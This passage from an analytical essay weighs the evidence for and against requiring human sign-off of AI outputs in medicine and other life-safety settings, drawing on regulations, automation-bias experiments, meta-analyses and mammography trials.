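The table compares the rules, including those that do not apply yet.

| Rule | Who must decide? | Is an explanation required? | Must anyone show that the explanation is accurate? |
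|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | No fixed person, but someone must be able to override the system | Users must be able to interpret the output; explanation tools only where applicable | No specific test |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | At least two people must confirm a match, with exceptions | As above | No specific test |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not specified | Yes, of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No specific test |
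| US exemption for decision-support software | The clinician, without relying primarily on the software | The clinician must be able to review the basis of the recommendation | No; the FDA recommends describing how the algorithm was validated |
| FDA authorisation of IDx-DR | The software gives the screening result | No | Not applicable; a trial measured the accuracy of the results |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent health professional | Yes, the clinical reasons for a refusal | No specific test |
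| EASA guidance (not binding) | Depends on the level of AI | Yes, where the user needs one | Yes, but with no numerical threshold |

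## Arguments for and against mandatory human sign-off

Human sign-off is a rule that a named person must approve a model's output before anyone acts on it. The argument for requiring it in life-safety settings, where a wrong action or a wrong failure to act can kill or seriously injure someone, has five premises:

1. Models make errors that nobody can rule out in an individual case.
2. A feature attribution cannot show that an individual prediction is right.
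3. The harm from acting on a wrong prediction may be irreversible.
4. A competent person with independent evidence will catch some of the errors.
5. Someone must be answerable for the decision.

All five are at least partly true, but they don't show that sign-off makes patients safer. Reviewers also reject correct predictions, and patients may be harmed while waiting for approval. Sign-off reduces harm only if catching errors prevents more harm than these wrong rejections and delays cause.

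### Errors by models and by people

Testing cannot guarantee that a model's next prediction will be right. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time gets one prediction in 20 wrong, and its confidence score gives only a rough idea of which one. But doctors also make errors that nobody can rule out, so the same premise could support requiring a model to check every doctor.

A radiologist's approval of a chest X-ray is not automatically safer than a program's. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review from January 2026, covers programs that clear normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. On average, the programs detected 97.8 per cent of abnormal X-rays and cleared 42.3 per cent of all X-rays. The review gives a range of 53.6 to 95.5 per cent for radiologists' sensitivity, depending on their experience and the type of abnormality. The comparison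 is indirect because the figures for radiologists come from other studies. Developers can also raise a program's sensitivity by lowering its threshold, but this leaves more normal X-rays for radiologists to read.

If 1,000 of 10,000 patients have an abnormal X-ray, a program with a sensitivity of about 97.8% would clear about 22 of them without a radiologist seeing their X-rays. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many a radiologist would have missed and how serious the missed conditions are.

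### Explanations, validation and interpretable models

The experiments with reviewers and the tests of heatmaps against model errors both support the premise that an attribution cannot show that a prediction is correct. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, conclude that regulators should be wary of requiring explanations for medical models. They think current methods are unlikely to provide transparency or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead, both internal (on new cases from the source of the training data) and external (on cases from elsewhere).

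Validation is a better basis than explanations for deciding whether to use a model, but neither can guarantee that a particular prediction is correct. The argument against requiring explanations is therefore compatible with human sign-off, as long as the reviewer has evidence other than the explanation for judging the prediction.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that hospitals can have both validation and explanations. They concede that a heatmap over a kidney doesn't show whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. They think patient records are different because each feature has a clear meaning. A clinician who sees that body mass index and blood glucose drove a prediction can consider whether that makes sense and report a suspected fault to the people who maintain the model.

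Such reports could be valuable for audits, but they are a weak basis for approving or rejecting a single output. A strange-looking feature may have a legitimate statistical role, as in the earlier example of age and blood pressure, and a sensible-looking list of features can accompany a wrong prediction. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, say such explanations leave people with "ersatz understanding". This may make a reviewer more confident in approving an output without giving them better grounds for doing so.

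In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes avoiding the problem by using models that people can read directly. She argues that an explanation that matched a complex model everywhere would be that model, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in a tenth of cases, nobody can tell whether the present case is one of them. This argument is weaker against SHAP scores, which do not imitate the model, than against explanations that do.

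Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules, which anyone can apply without a computer, had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

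A reviewer can also see what a readable model leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current charge, and many judges may not know this. A judge who read the three rules would see immediately that they leave it out too, and could consider it separately.

Rudin suggests banning complex models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a complex model to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. Either rule would be easier to apply to patient records than to X-rays, because a pixel has no meaning by itself. However, she argues that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

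An interpretable model may still need a reviewer, because people can fully understand a rule and still not notice that it gives the wrong answer for a particular patient. The three-rule model makes about as many errors as COMPAS. Readability may even make errors harder to catch. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people were worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes when they could see how it worked.

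### When waiting does harm

Irreversible harm is a good reason to check a decision before anyone acts on it. A right to appeal comes too late for a patient who has already had the wrong operation. But failing to act can also cause irreversible harm, and mandatory sign-off makes inaction the default until someone approves.

Doctors can also cause dangerous delays. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. Before seeing any AI advice, only 12 per cent chose the right response, which was a full dose of aspirin and immediate referral to an emergency department. Another 62 per cent would have arranged a stress test within two or three days, and 26 per cent would have asked the patient to come back in a week.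 If these first opinions had overridden a program's correct recommendation of the emergency department, most patients would have waited. However, the study tested a single case, and many physicians changed their answers after reading the advice.

A hospital needs real figures for both the deaths that human review prevents and the deaths that its delays cause before it can call review a safety measure. In a hypothetical case, review catches enough errors to save two lives among 1,000 patients but delays everyone's treatment by 20 minutes. If that delay raises each patient's risk of death by 0.3 percentage points, it would cause three deaths.

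In the most urgent cases, human approval can only be a formality. A public defibrillator analyses the heart's rhythm and prompts a bystander to give a shock if the patient needs one. The bystander may press the button but can't check the analysis, and the machine is there so that the patient doesn't have to wait for a doctor. In less extreme emergencies, staff could take the harmless steps immediately and require sign-off only for the dangerous ones. After a sepsis alert, for instance, a nurse could draw blood for tests and call a doctor at once, while the doctor decides on treatment.

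### What reviewers fix and what they spoil

Reviewers who catch some errors may still make the results worse. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the 950 correct outputs corrects 20 errors and adds 19, leaving 49. A reviewer who catches only 20 per cent of the errors, but wrongly overturns correct outputs at the same rate, corrects 10 and adds 19, leaving 59.

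| Errors caught | Outputs fixed | Outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 40% | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 20% | 10 | 19 | 59 |

The better reviewer achieves almost nothing overall, and the other adds nine errors. In general, review lowers the number of errors only if

*c* × *E* > *o* × (*N* − *E*)

where *N* is the number of cases, *E* the number of model errors, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *o* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. With 50 errors and a 2 per cent overturn rate, the reviewer has to catch more than 38 per cent of the errors to do any good.

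Review becomes harder to justify as models improve. If the model made only 10 errors in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who overturned the same 2 per cent of correct outputs would add about 20 errors, more than they could remove by catching all 10. The calculation also overstates the benefit of review because it assumes that every caught error becomes a correct decision. A doctor who rightly rejects a diagnosis of pneumonia may replace it with another wrong one.

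Some errors do far more harm than others, so they need to be weighted as well as counted. In the next table, a missed illness counts as 10 units of harm and an unnecessary treatment as 1. The table shows the net harm that review prevents in two extreme situations. Negative numbers mean that review adds harm.

| Situation | Reviewer catches 40% | Reviewer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses illnesses; the reviewer's mistakes lead to unnecessary treatment | 200 − 19 = 181 | 100 − 19 = 81 |
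| The model raises false alarms; the reviewer's mistakes dismiss real illnesses | 20 − 190 = −170 | 10 − 190 = −180 |

The reviewer who catches 20 per cent is well worth having in the first situation, but even the better reviewer is dangerous in the second. Most real models make both kinds of error. A hospital could therefore let one reviewer add care that the model did not recommend, but require a second opinion before anyone dismisses a serious warning.

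A 2 per cent overturn rate may be an underestimate. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet), reports that endoscopists disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16 per cent of all cases. At that rate, reviewers would wrongly disregard about 160 of every 1,000 outputs. Experienced examiners changed a right answer to a wrong one more often than beginners did, so seniority does not guarantee good overrides. The rate could be lower in routine work with a model that staff know well.

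### Automation bias among physicians

Automation bias makes reviewers less likely to catch errors. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether 223 physicians would notice that an AI's labels were wrong. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. Labels supposedly from an AI described half the patients as "highly sensitive" to a new drug and half as "lowly sensitive", but the labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

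In the first experiment, the drug raised the chance of recovery from 20 to 70 per cent. In the second, 70 per cent of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
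| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

By following the labels, the physicians missed some of the evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which is too few to show how such patients fare without the drug. The physicians could still have noticed that treated patients recovered equally often in both groups, but judging by their ratings, most apparently did not.

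Both groups in the second experiment gave ratings that were far too high, but the AI did not cause all of the excess, because people tend to overrate useless treatments when many patients recover without them. The effect of the labels is the gap of about 20 points between the two groups.

These conditions were unusually favourable to automation bias. The physicians had no medical history, test results or knowledge of the disease to check the label against, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any validation. As Vinas and colleagues acknowledge, deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The study also can't show that physicians trust an AI's mistakes more than a colleague's, because it had no comparison group whose labels came from a human expert. It is good evidence that seeing outcomes does not reliably correct a false belief, but weaker evidence about how doctors act when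 they can examine the patient. But the 457 clinicians in the experiment on respiratory failure did have case descriptions and X-rays, and a biased model still lowered their accuracy by 11 points.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

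This average hides opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. Two tasks from the same group of experiments show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

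Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, sign-off works best where the reviewer is better than the model, which is where a hospital has least reason to buy the model. People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems in their analysis, so the results are directly relevant to sign-off. On average, the analysis found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, although Vinas and colleagues cite it as evidence that the combination outperforms either.

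In October 2026 the same researchers published an automated update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers and reports similar results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Unlike the earlier analysis, the update found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave an explanation. The larger gains could arise simply because explanations make people follow a superior model more often, and the researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

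Neither analysis establishes whether sign-off is safe in hospitals. The experiments differ widely in their tasks and participants, and their scoring may give equal weight to a missed cancer and a needless biopsy. Choosing the better performer after seeing the results also favours that performer slightly, because part of its lead may be luck. Even so, the analyses make it unsafe to assume that a person and a model will correct each other's mistakes.

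### Who is answerable

Sign-off makes it easy to name the person responsible for a decision, but Green argues that this is often the wrong person. He reviewed 41 policy documents and found three approaches: restricting fully automated decisions, stressing human discretion and requiring "meaningful" human input. He concludes that none of these reliably protects people from an algorithm's errors, and that they can make a flawed tool look safe enough to use.

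One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores as long as they used their own discretion. The court was worried about the scores' errors and biases, but relied on judges to correct them. Green cites evidence that judges often override risk scores in ways that are harsher or racially biased. He argues that there is little evidence that a judge's oversight makes it safe to use a score that is too unreliable to use alone.

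In another example, police in Detroit wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief and the companies that produced the system blamed the investigators, and the detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green cites Elish (2019) for a long-standing pattern in which the operator nearest to a failure takes the blame, even though more powerful people designed the conditions that led to it.

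The same could happen in a hospital. A nurse who has to approve 200 outputs in a shift has little control over the model's threshold, its training data or the number of staff on duty. Managers and the developer control these things, and the law can hold them answerable whether or not a nurse approves each output. Sign-off still gives the patient a person to ask about the decision, and people may take more care when their name is on it. These are reasons to have a responsible clinician, but they don't show that the clinician's approval prevents errors.

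Green's evidence comes mostly from courts, the police and public services, where officials may have aims that the algorithm doesn't account for. It also includes a positive example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Many clinicians also want to keep the final say. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review from December 2025, cites a survey in which 84 per cent of radiologists considered their final review of AI readings fundamental. The result helps predict whether radiologists will accept a system, but it is little evidence about safety, and radiologists have a professional interest in the answer.

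### The Swedish mammography trial

The best large trial of AI in a life-safety setting kept radiologists in charge. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI support. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious areas.

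| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. They were the trial's main measure because a rise would have suggested that the new system was missing dangerous tumours. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the researchers' target of ruling out an increase of 20 per cent or more, but it doesn't prove that AI reduced interval cancers. Sensitivity rose by a statistically significant amount, and radiologists had less reading to do.

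The trial shows that a hospital can safely replace some second readings with software when at least one radiologist reads every mammogram. It didn't test whether that radiologist was necessary, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. It also didn't compare AI support with and without explanations, or separate the effect of the sorting from that of the detection aid. People who favour sign-off can cite the trial as an example of a successful system in which radiologists decide, while opponents can cite the improvement in screening after the researchers removed some human checks.

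Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, reports that a larger British trial is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether software can replace the second reader. Because the first reader stays, this trial will not show whether human sign-off is necessary either. A direct test would compare AI alone with AI plus a radiologist. An ethics committee might allow this first for the women at lowest risk. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, published in February 2026, examines software that would rule out extremely low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. More than 99 per cent of screening mammograms show no cancer, so such software could save a lot of reading time.

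### Designing a better review

Defenders of sign-off can reply that much of the evidence against it comes from badly designed reviews. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, for example, the physicians saw the AI's label before they had formed their own view. Green, though sceptical of oversight in general, cites evidence that asking people for a preliminary decision can improve their use of an algorithm. A large proportion of the physicians interviewed for *Nothing works without the doctor* (2022) wanted to complete their own assessment before using the system's advice to question it.

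Doctors who form an opinion first still seem willing to accept good advice. In the chest pain study by Goh and colleagues, physicians answered four questions, then consulted the language model GPT-4 and could change their answers. Average scores rose from 47 to 65 per cent among those who saw a white male patient, and from 63 to 80 per cent among those who saw a Black female patient. But no group saw the advice first, and the researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice, so the study can't show that answering first helps people catch errors. The dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues compared the two orders and found little difference in accuracy.

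Independent evidence probably matters more than the order. A radiologist who looks at the same faint shadow as the model may well miss it for the same reason, while a doctor who also has blood results can catch errors that the film doesn't show. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a CT scan that seems to show an infectious mass in a patient whose blood has no raised markers of infection. A heatmap cannot provide independent evidence because it comes from the model the reviewer is supposed to check.

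Reviewers also need time to check each output. The framework paper on mammography cites one study in which the workload of on-call emergency radiologists quadrupled between 2006 and 2020. If a hospital adds an approval step without adding staff, each case gets less attention. A reviewer who must approve 100 outputs in four hours has 2.4 minutes for each, including time to look up the patient's records.

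Reviewers also need real authority to reject an output. Some agencies make staff write a justification and get a supervisor's approval before they override an algorithm. This may prevent careless overrides, but if accepting an output takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a phone call, tired reviewers will accept more errors. Requiring a short reason for accepting as well as rejecting would remove that imbalance.

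Software could direct reviewers' attention by reporting when a prediction is unreliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography system that does this. It had a sensitivity of 93 per cent and a negative predictive value of 94.6 per cent, meaning that 94.6 per cent of the women it cleared had no cancer. In ordinary screening, a program that cleared everyone would have a negative predictive value above 99 per cent, so the test must have included an unusually large share of women with cancer. Neither figure measures whether radiologists became less prone to automation bias.

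Training reviewers helps only up to a point. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of how physicians respond to advice, suggests letting reviewers practise on a library of cases chosen to show a system's strengths and weaknesses. Cinà and colleagues regard training as the best remedy for misused explanations, and liken the problem to researchers' frequent misuse of *p*-values. But Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

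### Measuring whether the review works

Hospitals can't judge the quality of a review by how often reviewers disagree with the model. According to Green, some European guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is effectively automated. But in the worked example, the reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors overturns 39 of 1,000 outputs, and the one who catches 20 per cent overturns 29. A reviewer who overturned 39 outputs at random would have the same override rate as the one who catches 40 per cent, the best of the three, but would correct only about two errors and overturn 37 correct outputs.

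To tell them apart, a hospital has to find out later which outputs were right, including those the reviewer approved. For illnesses that take months to appear, it could also plant known errors among the routine cases and withdraw them before anyone acts on them. If reviewers caught 40 per cent of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 54 per cent. The 38 per cent needed to break even is well inside that range, so the hospital would need to plant many more errors or pool its results with those of other hospitals.

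The measurements have to continue after the model goes into use. When Goh and colleagues repeated their prompts in May 2024, GPT-4 sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of a visit to the emergency department. A reviewer who had learned to trust the earlier version could have approved a dangerous delay. The 2026 editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends that studies measure error detection, appropriate acceptance and rejection of advice, time and workload, all of which hospitals could also track in daily use.

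### When sign-off is a real check

Sign-off can work as a safety check, and not just as a record of who clicked "approve", under these conditions:

- The reviewer has relevant evidence that the model did not use, and enough skill to reach a judgement without the model.
- The reviewer records that judgement before seeing the output, unless the delay would endanger the patient.
- The hospital gives the reviewer enough time for each case and the authority to refuse without penalty.
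- Staff have a safe course of action ready if the reviewer refuses.
- Tests on the model's actual errors show that the review prevents more harm than it causes, including harm from delay.
- The hospital keeps checking approved and overturned outputs, and changes the review or stops using the model if results get worse.
- The developer and the hospital remain answerable for the model's performance after a clinician approves an output.

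A radiologist who reads an X-ray and checks the patient's blood results before looking at the model's prediction could meet the first two conditions. A nurse who sees a risk score, a list of SHAP values and an "approve" button does not meet the first condition without time to assess the patient.

If a review can't meet the conditions, the alternative depends on the model and the decision. Green would leave the decision entirely to people if the algorithm is untrustworthy and the case requires individual discretion. If the algorithm has passed rigorous tests and the decision needs little discretion, he would rely mainly on the algorithm, with people supervising. Diabetic eye screening with IDx-DR already comes close to the second arrangement.
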